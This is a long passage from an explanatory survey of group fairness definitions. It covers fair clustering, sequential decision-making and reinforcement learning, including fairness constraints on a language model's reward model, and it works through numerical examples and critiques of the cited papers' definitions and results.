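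Ghadiri and colleagues also prove that any fast algorithm that gets within a factor c of the optimum for ordinary k-means can be converted into a fast algorithm that gets within a factor 2c of the optimum for socially fair k-means. The conversion weights each person by one over the size of their group, so the weighted k-means objective is the sum of the two group averages. This sum is at least the larger average and at most twice it.

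In these experiments the cost measures how much a person differs from their cluster's centre in features such as age and education, not how far they travel. This difference can matter if a company chooses advertisements for a whole cluster based on its centre, as in one of Ghadiri and colleagues' examples. A person far from the centre then sees advertisements meant for somebody else, which may or may not harm them. The cost also depends on how the analyst scales the features. Ghadiri and colleagues give every feature the same variance, and another scaling could change which group appears worse served.

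### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness is based on the idea that if n people share k centres, any n/k of them are numerous enough to claim a centre of their own. It doesn't use protected groups. Chen, Fain, Lyu and Munagala published the definition in 2019, and *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) restates it. A clustering is proportionally fair if no set of at least n/k people would all be closer to some new centre than to their present ones. The new centre must be at the location of someone in the dataset. In an approximate version, a new centre counts as a violation only if it would cut the distance for every member of such a set by more than a chosen factor.

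In the eight-person example, n/k is 4. If both centres are at 0, all four blue people would gain from a centre at 10, so the clustering fails. The mixed clusters with one centre at each end pass, even though half the people travel 10. A new centre at 0 would help only the two red people assigned to 10, and one at 10 would help only the two blue people assigned to 0, so no set of four would gain.

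Proportional fairness protects any large and compact set of people, including groups that nobody specified in advance. But it offers little to a small or scattered minority. With five centres, a protected group with 10% of the population is too small to claim a centre on its own.

A related definition, which Dickerson and colleagues take from Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), applies to each individual. Each person should have a centre within the radius of the smallest circle around them that contains n/k people, or within a fixed multiple of that radius. The radius is larger in the countryside than in a city, so the definition allows people there to be farther from a centre. For the eight people the radius is 0, so only the separate clusters satisfy the definition.

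### Clusters with good and bad labels

All these definitions treat distance as the outcome. *Fair Labeled Clustering* (Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues, 2022) returns to cluster membership, but for cases where the outcome attached to each cluster is known. For example, an employer might divide a large pool of applicants into clusters, examine the applicant at the centre of each, and apply the resulting label (hire, shortlist or reject) to the whole cluster. Several clusters can get the same label. Applicants care about their label, not their cluster, so the fairness requirement applies to all the clusters with a given label taken together.

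Suppose each cluster is labelled positive or negative, and let Ŷ=1 for everyone in a positive cluster. The clustering satisfies Demographic Parity, as defined for classifiers, if each group's share of those people equals its share of the population. For example, suppose there are four red people at 0, four red people at 10, four blue people at 20 and four blue people at 30, with a cluster at each point. If an employer hires the clusters at 0 and 20, it hires half of each group and so satisfies Demographic Parity. Everyone is assigned to their nearest centre, but every cluster has a balance of 0 because it contains only one group.

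This requirement is also computationally easier than requiring equal shares in every cluster. Even with fixed centres, finding the best assignment with the required shares in every cluster is NP-hard. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that when the centres and their labels are fixed and the number of labels is constant, a program can find the best labelled assignment in polynomial time. There are only polynomially many ways to divide n people among a few labels. Once each person has a label, they can go to the nearest centre with that label, because no individual cluster has a quota.

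The employer can also limit how many people receive each label. An upper limit keeps hiring within budget, and a lower limit rules out a clustering in which nobody is hired, the equivalent of a lender who refuses everybody.

Esmaeili and colleagues add a legal argument for the looser requirement. A company could claim that equal shares in every cluster would cost too much, and use that to justify the disparate impact of clustering with no fairness requirement.

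The definition has the same weakness that Dwork and colleagues found in parity. The program fills its quotas by moving the people whose reassignment worsens the clustering least, and the definition doesn't require that those moved into the "hire" clusters would do the job well.

### Which definitions can hold together

Dickerson and colleagues (2023) examine which of these requirements conflict. Besides balance, they consider diverse centre selection, which requires each group's share of the centres to roughly match its share of the population. Researchers introduced it for summarizing data, where the centres represent everyone else. The table shows whether pairs of requirements can always be met on the same data.

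| | With balance | With diverse centres |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse centres | Yes, with a small allowance | |
| Smallest worst-group average | Not always, for 2 or more clusters | Not always, for 3 or more |
| A centre within each person's circle | Not always, for 2 or more clusters | Not always, for 3 or more |
| Proportional fairness | Not always, for 5 or more clusters | Not always, for 3 or more |

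Any balanced clustering can be adjusted to have diverse centres too, if the number of people from each group in a cluster is allowed to miss its limits by up to two. The adjustment at most doubles the greatest distance from a person to their centre. Two members of a cluster are at most twice as far apart as the greatest distance from its centre, so any member can become a centre. The algorithm picks new centres from the groups that have too few. If it picks several in one cluster, it splits the cluster among them and divides each group as evenly as possible, and the rounding can cause the limits to be missed slightly. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) improves the guarantees for k-center and gives the first constant-factor algorithms for k-median and k-means.

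There is no such limit in the other direction. The separate clusters of the eight people have one red centre and one blue centre, and everyone is at distance 0 from their centre. Imposing balance puts somebody at distance 10, so the ratio of the new cost to the old is infinite.

When both requirements apply, the definition of a centre also matters. The planner could put all eight people in one cluster around a red centre and name a blue person as the centre of a second, empty cluster. That would be perfectly balanced, with one centre of each colour. Dickerson and colleagues rule this out by counting only centres that have people assigned to them.

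The eight people also show why balance conflicts with minimising the worst-group average. The lowest possible value is 0, and only the separate clusters achieve it. Any finite multiple of 0 is still 0, so no balanced clustering comes within a finite multiple of the best value. Letting each cluster miss its balance target by one person doesn't help, because one cluster has at least four members and must still include both colours.

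Suppose a diverse-centres rule requires one centre of each colour, and three centres must serve three distant towns of equal size. Two towns are entirely blue, and the third is half red and half green. Only one centre can be blue, so one of the blue towns has no centre.

These are worst-case results, and the examples behind them rely on complete segregation. If two red and two blue people lived at each end of the line, clusters at 0 and 10 with one red centre and one blue centre would satisfy every requirement in the table. Real datasets fall between complete segregation and even mixing. Ghadiri and colleagues found that a balanced method failed to equalize the groups' costs on the census and credit data, and that Fair-Lloyd's clusters weren't balanced. On 20,000 census records, Dickerson and colleagues found that an algorithm that diversified only the centres could miss the balance limits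 by over five times as much as one that ignored gender.

Balance can also separate similar people. In the mixed clusters, two red people at the same location may have different centres. *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering* (Anderson, Das and colleagues, 2020) requires similar people to have similar probabilities of joining each cluster. Tossing a coin for each of the eight people would meet this requirement and give the groups equal expected shares, but with a centre at each end the average journey would be 5. Anderson and colleagues found that applying the requirement to every pair of people can force trivial solutions with long journeys, like this one, so they apply it only within each group when they combine it with group shares.

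### Equal Opportunity without a true label

Although clustering has no true label Y to show who is qualified, Abbasi and colleagues propose a counterpart of Equal Opportunity. As they see it, the criterion responds to differences in the groups' underlying distributions, so they compare each group's distance with the best that group could have had. A group's relative error is

(total distance for the group) / (total distance for the group if all k centres were placed for it alone)

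and the planner minimizes the larger of the two ratios.

Suppose we place one centre on a line with two red people at 0 and 2 and two blue people at 10 and 16. The lowest possible average distance to the centre is 1 if it serves only the red group and 3 if it serves only the blue group.

| Centre at | Average distance, red | Average distance, blue | Relative error, red | Relative error, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
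| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

A planner who compares average distances puts the centre at 7, and one who compares relative errors puts it at 4. In general, two groups can have the same average distance and the same relative error only if they also have the same best possible average, unless everyone's distance is 0. Abbasi and colleagues compare this conflict to the known incompatibilities between fairness criteria for classifiers.

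Requiring equal relative errors resembles Equal Opportunity in one respect, since both allow average outcomes to differ between groups. If a single centre is at 0, with red people at −1 and 1 and blue people at −3 and 3, the average distance is 1 for red people and 3 for blue people. No other single centre would lower either average, so both relative errors are 1. Similarly, when repayment rates differ between groups, a perfect classifier satisfies Equal Opportunity but violates Demographic Parity.

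The parallel fails in other respects. Relative error counts every member of a group, whether or not they are qualified, and adjusts only for how spread out the group is. If past discrimination scattered a group across the edge of a city, its best possible distance is large, so its relative error can be low even when its members have long journeys. The benchmark can also be 0, as it is for both groups in the eight-person example, and then the ratio is undefined or infinite. The planner can only estimate the benchmark, because computing it exactly is NP-hard. Abbasi and colleagues' algorithm uses estimates that may be up to about three times too high, and the error may differ between groups.

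On a census sample of 50 women and 250 men, the choice of criterion affected men's average distance more than women's. With one of Abbasi and colleagues' heuristics, minimizing the larger of the two groups' average distances gave averages of about 37,900 for women and 36,100 for men. Minimizing the larger relative error instead gave about 38,100 for women and 34,700 for men.

Labelled clusters allow a more literal translation of Equal Opportunity. If the data also contain a true label Y, such as later job performance, an employer could require that people with Y=1 be placed in positively labelled clusters at the same rate in each group. Esmaeili and colleagues' definition does not include this requirement. An employer with reliable performance records could instead train a classifier on them, so this version would apply mostly where clustering is least needed.

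It is also possible to condition on an attribute that seems a legitimate reason for different treatment. Blandin and Kash include this criterion, Conditional Demographic Parity, among those their framework covers. Applied to cluster membership, it becomes

P(J=k | L=l, Z=0) = P(J=k | L=l, Z=1)

for each cluster k and value l of the legitimate attribute L. Suppose a job requires a licence, which 60 of 100 people in group Z=1 hold and 30 of 100 in group Z=0. If the "interview" cluster contains half the licence holders from each group and nobody else, the overall rates are 30% and 15%, but the conditional rates are equal. In this case "qualified" means holding a licence. If group Z=0 had less access to the training, the criterion passes that disadvantage on.

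Blandin and Kash note that L plays a similar role to their idea of qualification, which depends on whether some available decision rule would have been good for both the person and the decision-maker. Their clustering example, on Chicago's electoral wards, uses only Demographic Parity. Equal Opportunity may add nothing here, because if every voter has an equal claim to representation, everyone is qualified and the two requirements are the same.

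## Demographic Parity in reinforcement learning as equal expected return

The obvious counterpart of Demographic Parity in reinforcement learning is to compare the groups' expected returns, where the return measures how well an episode went. But for a bank the return is usually profit, and two groups can be equally profitable while getting very different numbers of loans. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021), the published version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, therefore uses two rewards. The program maximises R(s,a), the decision-maker's reward for taking action a in state s. The fairness requirement applies to w(s,a), the benefit to the individual. In their loan model, w is 1 when the bank offers a loan and 0 when it refuses.

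### Equal benefit over time

A person's total benefit is the discounted sum of w over all steps, scaled by 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor:

W = (1−γ) × (w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …)

Demographic Parity holds when the groups have the same expected benefit:

E[W | Z=0] = E[W | Z=1]

In practice, Wen and colleagues allow a gap of up to ε. The scaling makes the step weights add up to 1, so W is an average in which earlier steps count more. With γ = 1/2, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so someone who gets a loan only at the first two steps has W = 0.75. Only the average has to match, so the groups may differ at any particular step, whereas Deng and colleagues require parity at each one.

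If a classifier's decisions don't change people's states, the expected benefit is the same at every step, so averaging over steps doesn't change it. When w is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 otherwise, that benefit is P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z), and the equation becomes ordinary Demographic Parity. The corresponding version of Equal Opportunity applies the same equation to people who are qualified at the start.

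### The linear program

Searching directly for the best fair policy is awkward. The chance that a person reaches a given state at the fourth step depends on the action probabilities at the first three, multiplied together, so the expected benefit is a complicated function of the policy. The standard solution is to choose frequencies instead of action probabilities. Let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time that people spend in state s with the decision-maker taking action a. These shares are at least 0 and add up to 1, and the program maximises

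sum over s and a of x(s,a) × R(s,a)

which is linear in x. The shares must also be possible in the MDP. If q(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, every state s′ must satisfy

sum over a of x(s′,a) = (1−γ) × q(s′) + γ × sum over s and a of x(s,a) × P(s′ | s,a)

The time spent in a state comes from people who start there and people who arrive from elsewhere. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s,a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s.

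To add parity, Wen and colleagues make the group part of the state and assume that it never changes. Everyone in a state marked Z=0 must then have started in group Z=0. If pz is the share of people who start in group z, that group's expected benefit is

E[W | Z=z] = (1/pz) × sum over states of group z, and over a, of x(s,a) × w(s,a)

Since pz is a fixed number, this is linear in x too, and a limit on the gap adds two linear inequalities. The whole problem is solvable in polynomial time, and they prove that the solution gives the best fair policy whenever one exists.

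If people could change group, a state marked Z=0 would contain people from both starting groups, and x could not separate them. The program would need a set of frequencies for each starting group, and requiring both sets to produce the same policy would multiply unknowns together, making the problem nonlinear. Recording each person's original group in the state would fix this, but then the policy could treat people differently because of a group they had left. Wen and colleagues doubt that these fairness requirements make sense for attributes that change.

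The method also needs a manageable number of states. When a bank decides on several applicants together, the state has to describe all of them, so six applicants with ten possible states each produce a million combined states.

### A coin flip, and a case with no fair policy

Wen and colleagues use a small example with γ = 1/2 to show that a fair policy may need to randomise. Half the people belong to a majority and half to a minority, and nobody benefits at the first step. Each majority member then moves to a state worth 1 at every later step, whatever the decision-maker does, so

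W = 1/2 × (0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 1/2

A minority member's benefit W depends only on the first action. Action 0 leads to a state worth 0 at every later step, which gives W = 0. Action 1 leads to a state worth 2 at every later step, which gives W = 1. A policy that always takes the same action therefore leaves a gap of 1/2 between the groups. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives the minority an expected benefit of 1/2 and closes the gap. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a fairness requirement can rule out every deterministic policy.

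The linear program gives the same answer. The minority's starting state has a total share of 1/4, because half the people start there and the first step has a weight of 1/2. Let x₁ be the part of that share in which action 1 is taken. The good state's share is half of x₁ plus half of itself, so it equals x₁. The minority's expected benefit is 2 × 2 × x₁, where one factor of 2 is 1/pz and the other is the benefit per step. Setting 4x₁ equal to the majority's 1/2 gives x₁ = 1/8, which is half of the starting state's share.

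The coin equalises only the expected values. Half the minority get 1 and the other half get nothing, while everyone in the majority gets 1/2, but this still satisfies the definition.

If the minority's good state is worth 0 instead of 2, the minority gets 0 under every policy and the majority still gets 1/2, so no policy can bring the gap below 1/2. The decision-maker can neither raise the minority's return nor lower the majority's to match it. The loan model avoids this problem because every loan offer counts the same.

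### The loan simulation

For their main simulation, Wen and colleagues used a search method that also handles large or continuous state spaces. It draws a batch of candidate policies at random, simulates them and ranks them by the size of the gap. If enough candidates are within the limit, it ranks those by the bank's reward. It then draws the next batch from around the highest-ranked candidates. The search may miss the best policy, but they prove that a policy it returns is very likely to meet the limit if enough episodes are simulated.

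They fitted the applicants' chances of repayment to the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, with white applicants as the majority and black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority. The fitted chances average 76% for the majority and 50% for the minority. The bank starts with the results of ten earlier loans to each majority applicant but seven to each minority applicant, to represent its thinner records on minorities. Each refusal adds 0.1 to an applicant's unfavourable count. The limit on the gap is 0.1.

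They compared their method with three others. The race-blind bank maximises its reward with no fairness requirement and ignores Z. The second bank ignores dynamics and equalises loan rates among applicants as they are at the start, as the designer of a classifier would. The conservative bank requires equal rates however the applicants' states might change, so in this model it must ignore the state.

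| Bank | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Ignores dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from imposing parity. The bank that did so but ignored dynamics cut the gap from 0.42 to 0.14, and modelling the dynamics removed only another 0.04. But the bank needed that further reduction to meet the limit, and it mattered more when the limit was tighter. Ignoring dynamics gave a gap of 0.079 with a limit of 0.05, and a gap of 0.052 with a limit of 0.025. Rates that are equal at first can drift apart because a refusal makes an applicant a worse risk and the bank learns only about the people it lends to.

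The bank's rewards probably differ by more than they appear to. In the parameters that Wen and colleagues list, a loan of 1 earns 0.173 in interest and an episode lasts 50 steps, so an applicant who repaid every loan would earn the bank less than 8.7, which is below the reported rewards. The program may add 10 to every reward, since the search weights candidates by their rewards and works properly only if these are positive. The conservative bank's 10.00 fits this explanation. At that interest rate, a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 85%, so a bank that must ignore the state does best to refuse everybody and earn nothing. If so, the race-blind bank earned 0.43 and the fair one 0.40, and parity cost about 7% of profit, not 0.3%. The listed parameters may also contain a mistake, because they contradict the statement that the bank makes a profit on the average applicant.

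In a smaller version with a finite number of states, the linear program reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 and the bank's reward from 0.69 to 0.68. None of these figures estimates what parity would cost a real lender, because Wen and colleagues chose the harm from a refusal, the bank's aversion to risk and the lengths of the records by intuition. They aimed to show what happens when a lender ignores dynamics.

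### Return parity

*Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses each group's reward to measure both fairness and performance. Each of the two groups has its own MDP, with the same states and actions but possibly different starting points, transitions and rewards. Return parity holds when the groups' expected returns differ by at most ε. Under this constraint, the program maximises the average of the two returns, weighted by group size.

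Return parity works well if the reward is users' satisfaction with the films a website recommends. The website's owners and users want the same thing, so R and w are the same, and return parity is Wen and colleagues' definition without the scaling by 1−γ. Chi and colleagues also suggest using return parity for predictive policing, with the reward defined as the ratio of crimes the police discover to crimes the program predicts. Equal returns would then mean that the predictions were equally accurate in both communities, but we would learn little about whether the policing benefited either community.

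In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) object to comparing groups by the decision-maker's utility when that utility differs from the groups' own interests, as it can with repeat loans. Suppose a bank earns 10 on each loan that is repaid and loses 50 on each default, and 100 people from each group apply in every period. In group Z=0, 40 people are certain to repay and 60 are certain to default, and the bank can tell which is which. In group Z=1, everyone has a 90% chance of repaying. The bank lends to the 40 people in group Z=0 who will repay and earns 400. It lends to all 100 people in group Z=1 and expects to earn 90×10 − 10×50 = 400. If the reward is the bank's profit, return parity holds exactly, but 40% of one group and 100% of the other receive loans. Under Wen and colleagues' definition, the gap is 0.6.

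Return parity can also be impossible. For example, an environment may have two states that nobody can leave, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. If γ = 0.9 and each group starts in a different state, the returns are 10 and 0 under every policy. The gap grows without bound as the reward in the first state increases.

To find out where a gap comes from, Chi and colleagues prove that it is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of three terms. One measures how much the groups' rewards differ, another how much the policies applied to them differ, and the third how much the states they visit differ. If both groups have the same rewards and policy, only the difference in states is left. (Chi and colleagues omit the factor 1/(1−γ) when they state this special case, but it is necessary. In the example above, the two distributions over states give average rewards of 1 and 0 per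 step, and the gap in returns is 10.)

Their algorithm therefore trains a recommender to earn a high return while making the states that the two groups visit look similar in the program's internal representation. On two datasets of real recommendations, it narrowed the gap in returns without losing performance. Matching the states is a stricter requirement than return parity. If one group is always in a state worth 1, and the other spends half its time in a state worth 0 and half in a state worth 2, their returns are equal even though they share no states.

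### Groups that respond differently, and fairness while learning

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) keeps the decision-maker's reward separate, as Wen and colleagues do, but lets each group respond to actions differently. For instance, the same loan might improve one group's credit scores more than another's. The paper sums rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, and requires every pair of groups to have expected returns within ε of each other.

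Wen and colleagues' formal assumption is narrower, requiring an action to have the same effects in both groups when taken in states that differ only in the group label. Their linear program doesn't need this assumption, since it works for any transitions that leave the group unchanged. Their coin-flip example breaks the assumption, because action 1 has an effect on the minority that it doesn't have on the majority.

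The larger difference concerns the period when the program is still learning. A bank that doesn't yet know how applicants will respond can't calculate which policies are fair. Wen and colleagues have the program choose actions at random at first, estimate the transitions from the results, and then switch once to the best policy that appears fair. In their test, the bank decided at random whether to lend to each of the first 100 applicants and used the learned policy for the next 900. Random lending is always fair in the loan model, but Satija and colleagues object that random choices aren't fair in general. In the coin-flip example they happen to be fair, but if the minority's good state were worth 4 instead of 2, random choices would give the minority an expected benefit of 1 and the majority 1/2.

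Satija and colleagues instead assume that the program starts with one policy known to be fair by some margin. As it learns, it uses optimistic estimates of other policies' reward and pessimistic estimates of their fairness, and tries only policies that are fair even by the pessimistic estimates. They prove that, with high probability, it never exceeds the limit during learning, and that its average loss compared with the best fair policy shrinks towards zero. They acknowledge that the starting policy is a strong assumption, but a program with no such policy and no information about its environment could be unfair in its first episode.

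Satija and colleagues illustrate the definition with circles and diamonds that start at similar distances from a goal on a grid. The circles move exactly as intended, but the diamonds often slip in the wrong direction and take longer to arrive. When the program has to equalise the times, it sends the circles by a longer route. Satija and colleagues accept that their method can hold back the better-off group when ideally it would help the other one, and this is the definition's main weakness. In clustering, Abbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by minimising the larger of the two groups' average distances. A decision-maker could similarly maximise the smaller of the two expected benefits, but this would no longer be Demographic Parity, since a gap could remain.

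All these methods impose parity as a constraint or build it into the training. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) instead proposes changing the rewards and dynamics that the program observes, so that an ordinary, unconstrained algorithm learns a fair policy. A regulator could make these changes without access to the algorithm.

### A definition that compares no groups

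*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness quite differently. A program must never favour one action over another that has a higher long-term reward, meaning the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow. The actions stand for choices that affect people. For example, when choosing which of two candidates to hire, the program may not favour the worse one. This definition involves no protected group and does not require people to benefit equally.

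The policy with the highest return always meets this requirement. In Wen and colleagues' simulation, the best policy for the bank was race-blind and had the largest gap of the four, 0.42. A bank could refuse every member of a group and still meet the requirement if doing so increased its long-term reward. The requirement protects people from a program's mistaken or premature preferences, but not from being ranked last by an accurate program.

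Choosing uniformly at random among all available actions also meets the requirement, since it favours none of them. But until the program knows which action is better, it has to give them equal chances, which can make learning the best policy extremely slow. For example, in a row of states, one action might move the program a step forward and the other send it back to the beginning, with the only large reward at the far end. A program that chooses at random must choose correctly 20 times in a row to get 20 states forward, which takes about two million steps on average. Jabbari and colleagues prove that any program that meets the exact requirement can take time exponential in the number of states to get reasonably close to the best policy. They also give an algorithm that needs only polynomial time for an approximate version of the requirement.

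### Parity in a language model's reward

So far, the reward has been specified in advance, but developers of large language models often learn it from people's preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies Demographic Parity to the reward model. A prompt's group Z can describe the user or the people the prompt mentions.

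The quantity they equalise isn't the reward. If r is the score of the response that people preferred and r′ is the score of the other one, the reward model gives the preferred response a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(r′−r))

of being the better of the two. Parity requires the average of p to be the same in every group. Suppose the scores are 1 and 0 for every prompt in one group, and 101 and 100 for every prompt in the other. In both groups p is 73%, so parity holds even though the average rewards differ by 100.

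This choice makes sense because the comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither p nor which responses the language model should prefer. Equal average reward, the direct counterpart of Wen and colleagues' definition, would therefore depend on an arbitrary constant.

Equalising p requires the reward model to agree with human judges equally well in each group. The preferred response is always the correct answer, so the rate of positive predictions is also the rate of correct ones, and Demographic Parity is the same as Equal Opportunity as defined for classifiers. A reward model could also satisfy parity perfectly while sharing the judges' prejudices, such as a preference for stereotyped responses to prompts about women.

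To limit the number of constraints, Choi and colleagues compare each group with a single reference group. Two groups that are each within 0.01 of the reference can therefore differ from each other by up to 0.02. They tested the method on an ordinary classification task using American census records about employment. The gap in Demographic Parity was 0.037 for a standard model, 0.026 for one adjusted after training, and 0.007 for their method. Accuracy was 87.7%, 87.9% and 88.9% respectively, and these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For language models, they prove that training on a fair reward produces a fairer policy than training on an unconstrained reward.

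## Parity at each step or over the whole period

Requiring equal expected return still allows a group to do worse at some steps if it does better at others. Some researchers instead require parity at every step. Others accept differences at individual steps but disagree about how to add up outcomes when different people apply at different times. Their definitions take four forms.

Stepwise parity requires equal rates at every step. If Ŷₜ is the decision at step t, then

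P(Ŷₜ=1 | Z=0) = P(Ŷₜ=1 | Z=1) for every t

Deng and colleagues use this form. Summed gaps, a looser measure, add up or average the step-by-step differences between the two sides over the period. Pooled parity divides all the loans a group received by all the applications it made, then compares this rate between groups. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) call pooled parity Equal Long-term Benefit Rate in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*. Feature parity requires the groups to end up with the same distribution of features, such as credit scores, but sets no condition on the decisions.

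### Equal steps with unequal totals

The first two rows of the table are an example from Xu and colleagues, and the last two are a reverse case.

| | Loans at step 1 | Loans at step 2 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, blue group | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 |
| Equal steps, red group | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 |
| Equal totals, blue group | 60 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 60 of 120 |
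| Equal totals, red group | 10 of 20 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 |

In the first example, the bank refuses everyone at step 1 and approves everyone at step 2. The gap is zero at each step, so any sum of the gaps is also zero. But over the whole period, 99% of blue applicants get a loan and only 1% of red applicants do, because the bank refuses everyone when nearly all the applicants are red. In the reverse case, the bank approves 60% of blue applicants and 50% of red applicants at step 1, then no blue applicants and 50% of red applicants at step 2. The approval rates differ at each step, but half of each group gets a loan over the whole period.

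A group's overall rate is the average of its rates at each step, weighted by each step's share of the group's applications. In the first example, the weights are 1/101 and 100/101 for the blue group and the reverse for the red group. Equal rates at every step guarantee equal overall rates if both groups spread their applications over time in the same way, or if the rates never change.

The sum of the gaps also depends on whether they keep their signs. If a bank approves 80% of blue and 20% of red applicants at one step and does the opposite at the next, the gaps are 0.6 and −0.6, which sum to zero. Squared or absolute gaps can't cancel, so they sum to zero only when approval rates are equal at every step. Limiting the sum of squared or absolute gaps is therefore a form of stepwise parity that tolerates some violations.

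Xu and colleagues object that per-step rates give the same loan a different weight at different times. In their example, the only red loan goes to the only red applicant at step 2, which brings the red rate at that step to 100%. If the bank gave that loan to one of the 100 red applicants at step 1 instead, the gaps at the two steps would be −0.01 and 1, and their sum would rise from 0 to 0.99. The red group would still have one loan, and the gap under pooled parity would still be 99/101. A bank that tried to minimise summed gaps would therefore favour people who apply when few others from their group do.

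This last result holds only if the totals are not discounted. The paper's formal definition discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 1/2, the red rate is 1% if the loan comes at step 1 and 0.5% if it comes at step 2. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues measure bias with undiscounted totals.

Pooled parity also has a drawback when different people apply at each step. In the reverse case, the bank refuses all 20 blue applicants at step 2, and they gain nothing from the 60 loans that other blue people received earlier. Compensation over time makes more sense if the same people apply repeatedly.

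### Definitions that follow one person

Xu and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' definition, equal expected benefit over an episode, has the same flaw as summing the gaps. For their example, they compute the difference in benefit between the groups as (0/1 − 0/100) + (100/100 − 1/1) = 0. This calculation treats the benefit at each step as a whole group's approval rate. In Wen and colleagues' loan model, however, an episode follows one applicant, and the benefit w is 1 or 0 for that person. If each of the 202 people in the example has a one-step episode, the average benefit is 100/101 for the blue group and 1/101 for the red group, so the definition detects the disparity.

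Parity in W amounts to pooled parity when everyone applies at every step. Each person's discounted total of applications is then 1/(1−γ) in both groups. Dividing the discounted total of loans by this number is the same as multiplying it by 1−γ, which gives W as Wen and colleagues define it.

The criticism is correct when an episode follows a population and the reward is itself a rate. Both are true of Chi and colleagues' policing example, where the reward at each step is the ratio of crimes discovered to crimes predicted, so a day with one predicted crime counts as much as a day with a hundred.

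### Stepwise constraints

Deng and colleagues also follow a randomly chosen person, over a fixed number of steps. Everyone stays for the whole episode, so Demographic Parity at each step implies equal totals, and the 101-applicant problem can't arise.

It can arise for their version of Equal Opportunity, which applies the condition to people who are qualified at the time:

P(Ŷₜ=1 | Yₜ=1, Z=0) = P(Ŷₜ=1 | Yₜ=1, Z=1) for every t

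Suppose each group has 100 members. In group Z=0, 10 are qualified at step 1 and 90 at step 2. In group Z=1, 90 are qualified at step 1 and 10 at step 2. The lender approves 20% of qualified people at step 1 and 80% at step 2 in both groups. Stepwise Equal Opportunity holds, but group Z=0 gets 2 + 72 = 74 loans for its 100 qualified applications, while group Z=1 gets 18 + 8 = 26. As a possible extension, Deng and colleagues suggest weighting each step's rate by that step's share of the group's qualified people. The weighted sum equals the group's total approvals of qualified people divided by its total qualified applications, which is the rate that the pooled version of Equal Opportunity compares between groups.

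Stepwise constraints make the problem harder to solve than Wen and colleagues' linear program. The lender can't see who is qualified, so it has to treat people with the same features alike, whether or not they are qualified. That condition multiplies unknowns together when it is written in terms of how often each state and action occur. The resulting problem is NP-hard in general, and Deng and colleagues use a commercial solver on it with a time limit of 300 seconds.

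The lender must also learn how people respond to its decisions. It estimates the probabilities of their responses from past episodes, adds a bonus for situations it has rarely seen, and tolerates a gap that shrinks as the data accumulate. After enough episodes, the guaranteed limits on the average gap and on the loss of reward both shrink roughly as one over the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other, so a person's credit score could jump from the lowest level to the highest in one step.

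Deng and colleagues tested their method on credit scores of white and black Americans, grouped into five levels, with eight decisions per episode. They gave the lender a strongly biased reward. In one group, it gains 0.1 times the score on a repaid loan and loses 0.9 times the score on a default. In the other, it gains 0.9 times the score and loses 0.1 times the score. On a single loan, the lender therefore breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment in the first group and 10% in the second. They compared their method with an unconstrained lender and with one whose objective includes a penalty for squared gaps between the groups. For a given return, their method left smaller gaps than the penalty did under both criteria, and its results varied less between runs. Because the lender's reward is so unusual, the experiment is better evidence that the constraints work than of what they would cost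 a bank.

### Supply, demand and the gradient of their ratio

A reinforcement learning program needs a signal at each step, but pooled parity is defined only on totals. Xu and colleagues therefore add two numbers per group to the MDP, supply and demand. For Demographic Parity, supply is the number of people from the group whom the bank approves at that step, and demand is the number who apply. For Equal Opportunity, both counts include only people who would repay. A group's Long-term Benefit Rate is its expected total supply divided by its expected total demand. A policy's bias is the highest group rate minus the lowest. With only one step, zero bias is the ordinary classifier criterion.

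Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by estimating how a small change in its action probabilities would change the expected return. They rely on the return being a sum over steps, and a ratio of two sums isn't one. Xu and colleagues solve this with the quotient rule from calculus. If ∇ denotes the effect of a small change in the policy, then

∇(supply / demand) = ∇supply / demand − supply × ∇demand / demand²

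Total supply and total demand are each sums over steps, so the usual methods can estimate every term on the right. Writing r for the group's current rate, the right side becomes

(∇supply − r × ∇demand) / demand

Apart from the division by total demand, this is the ordinary gradient for a program whose reward at each step is supply minus r times demand. If r is 0.4, each approved application adds 0.6 to the reward and each refused one subtracts 0.4.

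The program maximises the bank's return minus α times the squared bias, where α sets the importance of fairness. Xu and colleagues combine all the terms into a single advantage function, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. They run proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

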